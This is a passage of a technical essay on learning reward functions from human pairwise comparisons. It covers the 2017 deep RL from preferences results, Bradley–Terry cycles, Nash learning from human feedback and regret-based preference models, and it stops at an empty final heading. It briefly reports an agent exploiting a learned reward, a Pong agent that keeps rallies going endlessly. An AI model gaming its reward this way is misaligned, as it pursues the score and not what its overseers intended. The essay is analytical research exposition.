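Christiano and colleagues then tried goals for which they had no reward function. About 900 comparisons taught Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and start again. Another 800 taught the Half-Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg. Each took less than an hour of human time, while the backflip agent, by OpenAI's account, practised for about 70 simulated hours. With roughly 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It did so almost exactly for much of an episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

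These are the most interesting results in the paper, but they have the thinnest evidence. The researchers gave the comparisons themselves, so the runs do not show that an outsider could teach a new behaviour. They also judged success by eye and published videos instead of success rates. This is less of a problem for the backflip, since anyone can watch the video and see the robot flip, but a video does not show how often training would succeed if repeated. The GitHub reproduction includes one successful repeat, of the Enduro behaviour.

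Researchers still often act as their own raters. In 2026 the *LEMUR* team trained a simulated cheetah robot on 200 comparisons from each of two team members, one who preferred fast running and one who preferred calm, low-effort movement. The team presents this as a feasibility demonstration and does not claim to have measured how non-experts would do.

According to the 2017 paper, it is unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand for the new behaviours. This was already doubtful for the backflip, since the team's own formula worked. Writing such a reward has since become much easier. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a goal in plain English and a description of the robot in code, and GPT-4 wrote the reward function. Researchers who watched the videos judged that the robot, Hopper, did a backflip in all 100 test runs. How hard a goal is to write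 down depends partly on the tools available.

Human judgement was still needed with GPT-4. One goal was for Ant to lie down, but the instruction did not specify which way up, so a user had to watch the trained robot and ask for the other way. Xie and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite the reward. As in 2017, the person recognised the right behaviour on sight, but could now explain what was wrong in a sentence instead of through hundreds of choices.

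### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the algorithm one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These tests used only synthetic comparisons, generally 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

Choosing pairs at random sometimes worked better than choosing them by how much the three reward models disagreed. The researchers also tried replacing the three models with one. Disagreement can't be measured with a single model, so this version also had to choose pairs at random. The right comparison is therefore with the random-pairs version, because comparing it with the full algorithm would mix the effects of two changes.

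Clip length made a large difference. On the robot tasks, the researchers found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and beyond that their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clips for which this proportional growth had begun, which were one to two seconds long. They therefore chose the length as a compromise about raters' time, without particular regard to how long a task takes.

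The researchers also compared training on scores with training on comparisons. For scores, the synthetic rater reported each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number. An exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied widely in size. That made the totals hard to predict, but it was easier to predict which of two clips had the larger total. In the Atari games, the researchers avoided this problem by reducing rewards to little more than their sign, and neither approach was consistently better.

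This is useful evidence about training networks, but it cannot test the original argument for comparisons, that people compare more consistently than they score, because a synthetic rater does both with perfect consistency. None of the ablations removed the assumption that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, though a rater that makes no errors would have been a poor test of that assumption.

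Another ablation collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting Pong agent kept rallies going endlessly, an example of optimising too hard against a learned reward.

### The price of a comparison

Christiano and colleagues estimated that renting a computer to train one Atari agent for a day cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, the researchers argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

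The estimate covers only one successful training run. Getting to that point can cost much more. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a project that used about $850 of computing over eight months, partly because every test needed several repeats. The estimate also assumes that a person paid the minimum wage can answer in a few seconds. If each comparison took a specialist an hour, 5,000 of them would take about two and a half years of full-time work, and the specialist's pay would cost more than the computing.

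### Complex bodies, simple goals

The 2017 paper calls its tasks complex, which is a fair description of the robots' many-jointed bodies and the games' images. The Atari reward model took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and had to learn which of those numbers mattered.

The goals were simple. The robots' reward functions depended on distances, positions and velocities, and involved at most squares and products of two such quantities. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for these tasks. They used a neural network so that the same set-up could handle goals like the backflip.

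The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques, the twisting forces that the robot applies at its joints. The standard versions of these tasks include this penalty, but torque does not show up directly in a video. Removing it was reasonable, since otherwise they would have graded the agents on something raters could not judge. But the owner of a real robot might well care about torque, because straining the joints wastes energy and wears out motors.

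The contractors' instructions show even more clearly how much of the goal the researchers had already worked out. For Hopper, the "first priority is for the center of the robot to move to the right", and if two clips are roughly tied, contractors were to choose the one with the higher centre. This could quickly be turned into a formula, since ten times the speed to the right plus the height would rank most clips in roughly the same order.

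Whoever wrote the instructions for Reacher had to decide even the shape of the reward before the contractors saw any clips. Under the instructions, the arm should stay close to a red dot, and being near for a while and then far is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. The average distance is the same, but the average squared distance is 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second. So a penalty on squared distance ranks the clips as the instructions require, while a penalty on plain distance would score them equally.

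Atari contractors received more than a sentence or two of instruction. They first played the game themselves for five minutes, and a guide listed what counted as good and bad. In BeamRider, shooting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad. If the player was already dead when a clip began, contractors were to treat the clip as average play.

The contractors were therefore passing on a goal that somebody had already put into words. Their work tested whether a neural network could learn such a goal from people's fallible judgments of short clips, and on most tasks it could. It did not test whether raters could supply a goal that nobody had worked out in advance. The backflip came closer to testing this, because the researchers knew roughly what they wanted but could settle the details, such as how a good landing looks, one choice at a time.

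### Hard to write down and hard to judge

OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A goal can be called complex because it is hard to specify or because it is hard to judge, and comparisons help only with the first difficulty. People can still point to better and worse examples of a goal that is hard to write down, but if they cannot tell which example is better, asking them more often does not give them the knowledge they lack.

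*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person cannot perform others but can still judge them, such as the robot's backflip. In a third group, a person cannot judge the results unaided, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or a flaw is too subtle to notice. For instance, only a player about as strong as the Go program AlphaZero can tell whether a move it proposes is good.

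They compare the step from demonstrating to judging with the distinction in computer science between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems for which it can at least check a proposed answer quickly. A completed sudoku, for example, takes moments to check, however long it took to solve. Learning from comparisons similarly relies on checking being easier than searching, because the agent does the searching and the rater only has to check, so it loses this advantage when checking is just as hard.

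Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, make a similar distinction between tasks that can be judged directly and tasks that can't. A program can score a board game and a person can judge whether a car is driving well, but they class designing a transit system as beyond human judgement. People might be able to judge an economic policy by its results after several years, but that is far too slow for an algorithm that needs thousands of answers. Both papers propose using AI to help the human judge. This one breaks a hard question into easier ones, and the other has two systems argue against each other.

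The two difficulties can occur separately or together:

| | Easy to judge from a clip | Hard to judge from a clip |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to write as a formula** | Hopper moving to the right | Low torque at the joints |
| **Hard to write as a formula** | An elegant backflip | A well-designed transit system |

All the numerical results from 2017 come from goals that already had a formula, and the researchers also intended those goals to be easy to see. The claim that comparisons can also teach goals that are harder to write down is supported by only three behaviours, all rated by researchers: the backflip, the one-legged run and driving level with other cars. The researchers did not try to teach any goal that raters could not judge.

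Qbert may have done so by accident. Its goal is easy to state: change the colour of the blocks, stay on the board and avoid the enemies. But if the researchers' explanation is right, contractors could not reliably follow the game in 1.7-second clips. The synthetic rater read the reward directly, and agents trained on its preferences eventually played nearly as well as those trained on the real score.

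## What must be true of choices for one score to explain them

A reward model scores every option, such as a clip or a chatbot's answer, even if no set of scores could have produced the raters' choices. The Bradley–Terry model can be tested because the choice probabilities for some pairs determine the probabilities for others.

### Odds that multiply

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B by two to one, and B to C by three to one. If one score explains their choices, they must prefer A to C by six to one, or about 86 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 70 or 95 per cent, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

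This follows because log-odds in the model are differences between scores. Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds of choosing A over B, and $r_A$ for the score of A. Add up the log-odds on a round trip from A to B to C and back to A, and the scores cancel:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs, some set of scores fits the probabilities exactly. The proof constructs these scores by setting one option's score to zero and adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons to get each of the others. All chains to the same option give the same score because every cycle sums to zero.

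The condition applies only to pairs that raters have compared. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, there is no cycle to check and a score always fits. If they compare every pair among ten answers, nine independent score differences must explain 45 probabilities, so the model can fail in 36 independent ways.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive an equivalent condition from how a dataset is built. If a developer draws the winning answer for each prompt from one source and independently draws the losing answer from another, the Bradley–Terry model holds. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. They also prove that any preferences that fit the model could have come from a dataset built this way. They warn that the model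 may not fit if the developer makes each winning answer by editing the losing one, since the two answers are then dependent.

### Noise, cycles and strengths that do not add up

Inconsistent answers can still fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the lower-scoring option some chance of being picked. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Thurstone's idea that raters' impressions of an option vary leads to exactly this model if the variation follows a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with the same shape for every option.

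Three single answers can form a cycle by chance. A rater who finds A, B and C equally good and picks at random will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse, a quarter of the time. A cycle is evidence against the model only if it appears in the probabilities, meaning that the rater usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can produce this pattern, because A would have to score higher than itself. Psychologists call the absence of such cycles weak stochastic transitivity.

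Choices can also have a clear order from best to worst and still not fit one scale. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses an example to distinguish this case from a cycle. Two students, Jim and Bob, each ask their adviser to choose between three meeting places, two at a time: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). The table compares the advisers' choices with the two-to-one and three-to-one example.

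| | A over B | B over C | A over C | A over C if one score explained the first two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to one, three to one | 67% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | 99% |

The choices of Jim's adviser form a majority cycle because she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent within each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim pools the days. A score that took the day into account would explain all her choices.

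The choices of Bob's adviser contain no cycle, since he usually prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. But he chooses A over C only 70 per cent of the time, far below the 99 per cent that one score would require. A ranking that changes from choice to choice cannot explain this either. If he ranks A below B only 10 per cent of the time and B below C only 10 per cent of the time, he can rank A below C at most 20 per cent of the time, yet he chooses C over A 30 per cent of the time.

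### How a sensible rater produces cycles

A rater who weighs several attributes can have circular preferences without changing their mind. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience. But the employer prefers the third to the first, because their IQs differ by 6 points.

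A rater comparing chatbot answers could easily do the same, choosing the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious and the clearer one when it isn't.

Tversky designed an experiment to elicit such cycles. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles was much harder to see than the difference in prize. He selected eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates because they seemed likely to form cycles. Each of the eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks.

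Six of the eight students had majority cycles. One student chose the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time. If one score had explained the choices between neighbours, the odds in favour of the $5.00 gamble would have been about 385 to 1.

In a second experiment, undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students who passed a screening test, 31 per cent of triples of applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20 per cent that Tversky expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes answer inconsistently.

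Tversky also proved that a rater who compares options on three or more attributes, one at a time, and then adds up the advantages and disadvantages is sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. In that case, the rater makes the same choices as someone who gives each option a total score and picks the higher one. If small differences count for proportionally less than large ones, as with the employer's IQ threshold, some set of options will produce a cycle. Showing two options side by side probably encourages this kind of comparison, since it makes each attribute easy to check across both.

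Psychologists have argued about these experiments ever since. A 1985 reanalysis found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) used more accurate methods and found violations in three. Regenwetter and colleagues raise a larger objection, that Tversky's students, like Jim's adviser, may have had a consistent ranking at every moment but changed it between sessions. They tested this explanation on 107 datasets that pooled answers from many people, and found significant violations in only four, about as many as chance would produce.

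Ranyard and colleagues tested both explanations on data from Tversky's experiment and four replications, which had 116 participants, 26 of whom took only a screening test. The evidence strongly supported a model with majority cycles for 41 participants, and for 27 it strongly supported a model with violations that no mixture of changing rankings can explain. So some people's judgements appear to be circular, though all five experiments used gambles that Tversky had designed to elicit circular choices.

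The evidence for the threshold rule itself is weaker. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any rule of this type, and Ranyard and colleagues usually got a better fit from a model in which people weigh all the differences against each other.

This dispute matters less for reward models than for psychology. Jim's adviser passes Regenwetter and colleagues' test because changing rankings explain her choices. Even so, no single score per meeting place can reproduce those choices. A reward model can likewise fail to reproduce raters' choices if they depend on something missing from its input.

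### What fitting recovers when no score fits

The fitting procedure still returns scores when the assumption fails. Pukdee and colleagues show which ones. Up to constants, minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij} \,\|\, \hat p_{ij}\big)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the real probability that raters prefer option $i$ to option $j$, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability that the scores predict, and $w_{ij}$ is how often the pair appears in the data. The KL divergence measures here how far apart two choice probabilities are. Fitting thus finds the closest approximation that one score allows, and closeness on frequently compared pairs counts most.

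Collecting more comparisons does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic comparisons among 16 items. Some comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model, and others violated it in a controlled way. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the best possible ones in both cases. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where Bradley–Terry held and 6.6 points where it did not.

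An example from Tversky shows why the choice of pairs matters. A customer plans to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089. Power steering seems worth the small increase in price, then so does a radio, then power brakes, until the car costs $2,593. The customer may then prefer the basic car, because the extras together are not worth $504. If a dataset contains only the single-step comparisons, a score can fit them perfectly and rank the most expensive car first. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the most expensive car directly with the basic one.

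Fitting can reverse an order even when raters have compared every pair and the majority was right every time. In an example of Xing's, the true values of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, meaning the values that raters would give them with enough time and information. Raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, so it should clearly come first. But if the three pairs appear equally often, fitting gives these scores and predictions:

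| Answer | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| B | 1.11 |
| A | 0.98 |
| C | 0 |

| Pair | Raters' choices | Prediction from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The log-odds for the three pairs are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. For one score to fit, the log-odds of A over C would have to be 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, a preference of about 92 per cent. The actual preference is 60 per cent, so the fitted scores give a prediction that is off by 13 percentage points for each pair.

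B ranks first because it beats C so often. When all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by average win rate, which is 60 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B. If raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C, A's score moves ahead of B's by about 0.1. A policy trained to maximise the score would therefore switch from B to A because the mix of comparisons had changed, even though no rater had changed their opinion.

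### Two meanings of an even split

Xing's 60 and 88 per cent come from differences in how easily raters notice things. B and C might be two versions of one paragraph, the second with a glaring mistake. A might take a different approach that is better but slow to check against either. Xing writes the log-odds for a pair as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, $\beta$ is how much of that difference gets through to the rater's choice, and $\eta$ is a bias that has nothing to do with the difference, such as a habit of picking the left-hand answer. In the example, $\eta$ is zero. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 for B against C but only 0.2 for A against C, so a difference twice as large has a fifth of the effect.

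If $\beta$ were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the scores, and the Bradley–Terry model would still hold. When $\beta$ varies from pair to pair, the log-odds generally do not sum to zero around cycles.

A split close to 50–50 can therefore mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way raters rarely notice. A reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores in both cases. Those scores are badly wrong if one answer contains a well-hidden error that would cost the user a lot of money.

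We cannot tell from the labels which case applies, because they depend on $\beta$ and $\Delta$ only through their product. A difference of 0.4 with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 4 with $\beta = 0.1$ both produce log-odds of 0.4. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the product more precise but does not separate $\beta$ from $\Delta$. Xing proves that if biases are unrestricted, any assignment of true values can explain any set of choice probabilities.

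Low attention also makes each label less informative. When $\beta\Delta$ is small, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows at least in proportion to $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$. Halving $\beta$ therefore roughly quadruples the number needed, and at $\beta = 0$ no number of labels is enough.

Xing suggests recording something besides the choice, such as how long it took. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. The effect of the same difference on people's choices also varied sixfold between participants, which is direct evidence that $\beta$ is not constant.

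However, the experiment varied only a difference that people could see. A rater might take a long time to choose between two answers with a large but hidden difference, or choose quickly because nothing seemed wrong, and response times would then be misleading too.

### A test on chatbot votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Scores for 32 models have 31 free differences, so the votes on 74 pairs could depart from a single scale in 43 independent ways.

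Any set of log-odds splits into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. In the Arena votes, the remainder made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared size. Chance alone produces some remainder in any finite set of votes, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The simulated remainder averaged 2.5 per cent. A remainder as large as the observed one was rare ($p = 0.008$), so a single score per model is very unlikely to have produced these votes.

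The misfit is small, though. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. For an evenly matched pair, 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate, far less than the 13 points in Xing's three-answer example. The evidence for a misfit also weakened, to $p = 0.06$, when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models.

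The test also doesn't show where the cycles come from. The votes pool many people and many prompts, and pooling alone can produce cycles, as it did for Jim's adviser. One model might do better on code and another on poems, so each pair's result would depend on what its voters happened to ask. A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so it would not have that problem. The votes are therefore good evidence against one score per chatbot, but weaker evidence against one score per answer.

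### Is a close approximation enough?

The Arena result can support using a single score. If the best scores predict win rates to within a couple of points, the assumption is false but useful, like treating the Earth as a sphere. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives this argument some theoretical support, with guarantees for learned rewards that hold even when the Bradley–Terry model does not. The guarantees include an extra term for the part of the preferences that no available score can capture, so they are useful only where that part is small.

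One can also argue for leaving cycles out on purpose. Most of Tversky's participants said that people should be transitive, and one who saw his own cycles said he must have made a mistake. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Tversky doubted that cycles were always irrational, since shortcuts like the employer's may come very close to a person's true preferences with much less effort. On that view, a score that leaves out the occasional cycle could be closer to what the person wants than the choices are.

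A small average error is weak evidence that the scores are accurate for any particular pair. A policy trained on the scores moves towards the highest-scoring answers, so the order of the best few matters far more than the order of the rest. In Xing's example, only the comparison between A and B decides the winner, and the fitted scores rank those two in the wrong order. Similarly, the average error could be small over thousands of ordinary pairs even if the error is large on a pair that raters seldom saw.

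Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy can also have the higher average score and still lose most comparisons, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 10 on 30 per cent of occasions and −2 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 1.6, but raters would prefer its answer only a third of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether the sizes of the scores mean anything beyond predicting choices.

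### Doing without the score

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two answers to a prompt and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. It can represent cycles because it does not place answers on a single scale. It also depends much less on which pairs were in the training data, because it does not rate an answer by its results against the others in the dataset.

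Without a score there is nothing to maximise directly, so the goal has to change. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. These probabilities define a game in which each of two players picks a policy and tries to win the comparison. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching. An equilibrium policy always exists, and people prefer its answers at least half the time against any rival. Economists and computer scientists also call this solution a maximal lottery or a von Neumann winner. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses it to rank AI agents when people's pooled preferences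 form a cycle.

In Xing's example, the equilibrium policy always answers A, because A beats both alternatives. For Jim's adviser, it would pick each meeting place a third of the time, much as a good rock-paper-scissors player mixes moves.

The equilibrium also changes less abruptly when the mix of raters changes. Munos and colleagues imagine three answers and three groups of people. Each group has a firm preference between a different pair of answers and no preference between the other pairs. The pooled preferences form a cycle. If the first group makes up 32 per cent of the population and the other two 34 per cent each, a policy that maximises a fitted score always gives the first answer. If the shares are 34, 33 and 33 per cent, it always gives the second. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each answer with a probability within two percentage points of a third.

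Training works much like RLHF. The current policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the one that training started from, which avoids storing many past policies. Munos and colleagues tested the approach on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, so the comparison with RLHF did not directly measure what people preferred.

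Later work has extended the idea. Raheja and Pochhi describe EGPO, an algorithm whose final policy also converges to the equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the game to train diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, with a KL penalty that keeps both players close to the starting model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) compares both methods with voting rules and proposes a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size, which is relevant to handling disagreement among raters.

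*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one, and predicts a choice from how often a random draw from one spread beats a random draw from the other. When the spreads have different shapes, the predicted choices can form a cycle. Suppose answer A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, answer B is equally likely to score 1, 6 or 8, and answer C is equally likely to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. All three averages are 5, so a policy trained on the averages would learn nothing about the cycle.

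Dropping the score has drawbacks. A preference model predicts which of two answers people would choose, but doesn't measure whether either is good enough to use. An equilibrium may also be a random mixture of answers, which would be odd in a system that gives medical advice. And a preference model learns from the same labels as a reward model, so if raters split evenly between two answers because they missed a serious mistake in one, it will predict an even split.

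## What short clips can say about a long task

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge a clip partly by what it leads to. Their example compares two clips of fast cars near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward and the crash has not happened yet, so the first clip has the higher partial return, and the 2017 formula predicts that raters will prefer it.

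### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done from the same start. Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger and loses one point per step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the charger, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the 2017 formula predicts that raters will choose each equally often.

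Regret also takes account of where the clip starts and ends:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the partial return, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of situation $s$, the total reward the best policy would collect from there on.

| | Two steps towards the charger | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
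| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

In the 2017 formula, the log-odds of choosing the first clip are $R_1 - R_2$. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic curve but replace partial return with regret:

$$\log\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1$$

When the regrets differ by 4, the second formula predicts that raters will choose the robot heading for its charger 98 per cent of the time.

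The two formulas give the same prediction when both runs start in the same situation, continue to the end of the task and involve no luck. Their predictions differ for clips cut from longer runs.

Partial return and regret also differ when luck is involved. Knox and colleagues then compare each action with the best one available before the outcome is known, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning $w$ points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 10. A rater who always picks the higher partial return prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so no number of these answers would show whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the safe clip to both gambling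 clips if $w$ is 9, and both gambling clips to the safe one if $w$ is 11.

### The delivery van

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move subtracts one point, or two on brick. Some squares contain coins, which add a point, or roadblocks, which subtract one. Participants learned these rules with the points expressed as money, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

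Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At those losses, the regret formula typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent, and partial return about 54 per cent. Both improvements over guessing were small, but regret's was nearly twice as large.

The researchers then learned a reward function under each assumption and worked out the best policy for it. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, regret produced a near-optimal policy more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both always produced one, although the regret policies usually scored slightly higher. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data solely to improve the partial return results, and without that part the partial return policies did worse than driving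 at random.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action, which is doubtful in a hard task. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a rater who wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right. This rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. A program built on the assumption that the rater knows the best route will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge.

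Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its partial return plus the rater's estimate of the reward still to come. Their method learns both parts from the raters' choices, so a rater's false belief changes the learned estimate but not the learned reward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which raters only need to understand how the current policy will behave after the clip.

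### A constant that no comparison reveals

Partial return needed the extra data because comparisons between clips of equal length leave the reward's absolute level undetermined. Adding a constant $c$ to every step changes none of the predicted choices, but it raises the total for an episode of $T$ steps by $cT$, which depends on how long the agent keeps going. Take a van that can reach its destination in ten steps, hit a sheep in one, or drive around for 100 steps without arriving anywhere. With ordinary road all the way, the totals are:

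| Added to every step | Reach the destination | Hit the sheep | Drive around for 100 steps | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | −50 | −100 | Destination |
| +2 | 61 | −48 | 100 | Driving around |
| −20 | −159 | −70 | −2,100 | Sheep |

All three reward functions fit the same comparisons of equal-length clips equally well. A van trained on one learns to deliver its parcel, while training on another teaches it to avoid arriving. With the third, it learns to crash as soon as possible because each further step carries a large penalty.

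Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every episode the same length. They also shifted the average reward to zero, but that sets the constant by convention rather than from raters' answers. Another solution is to compare clips with different numbers of steps. If one clip reaches the destination after one step and the other runs for three, adding $c$ to every step's reward changes the difference between their partial returns by $-2c$, so the answers give information about $c$. The extra comparisons in the van study were of this kind. Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing $c$ also changes which actions are best and therefore how much regret each clip has.

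A chatbot's reward model usually scores a whole answer as one step, so adding a constant to the reward raises every answer's score equally. If an agent instead received a learned reward at every step and could decide when to stop, the constant would add up over the steps and could change when the agent stopped.

### When the wrong formula does little harm

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that a method based on partial return works so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Regret is also a sum over steps, so the usual fitting procedure still works, but the number it learns for each step is no longer a reward. It is an estimate of the *advantage*:

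$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. For the robot near its charger, a step towards the charger has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2.

An agent trained on exact advantages as if they were rewards still learns the best policy. The highest total it can get is zero, which it gets only by choosing a best action at every step. It also learns faster, because the reward for each step immediately shows whether that step was a mistake.

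Because estimated advantages contain errors, the constant matters again. If the estimates for the best actions are slightly above zero, the agent may find a loop whose estimated advantages add up to more than zero and repeat it forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this with synthetic raters that judged by regret, in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. In each run, they compared using the estimated advantages as rewards for training with always taking the action that had the highest estimated advantage. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better approach was correctly predicted by whether the loop with the highest total estimated reward had a positive or negative total. Including clips that continue past the end of an episode, with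 steps in which nothing happens, brought the estimates for the best actions closer to zero.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer without adding scores from later turns. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those effects, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. Knox and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on partial return, because it often leaves an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging an episode.

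### Stuck at the top of the ladder

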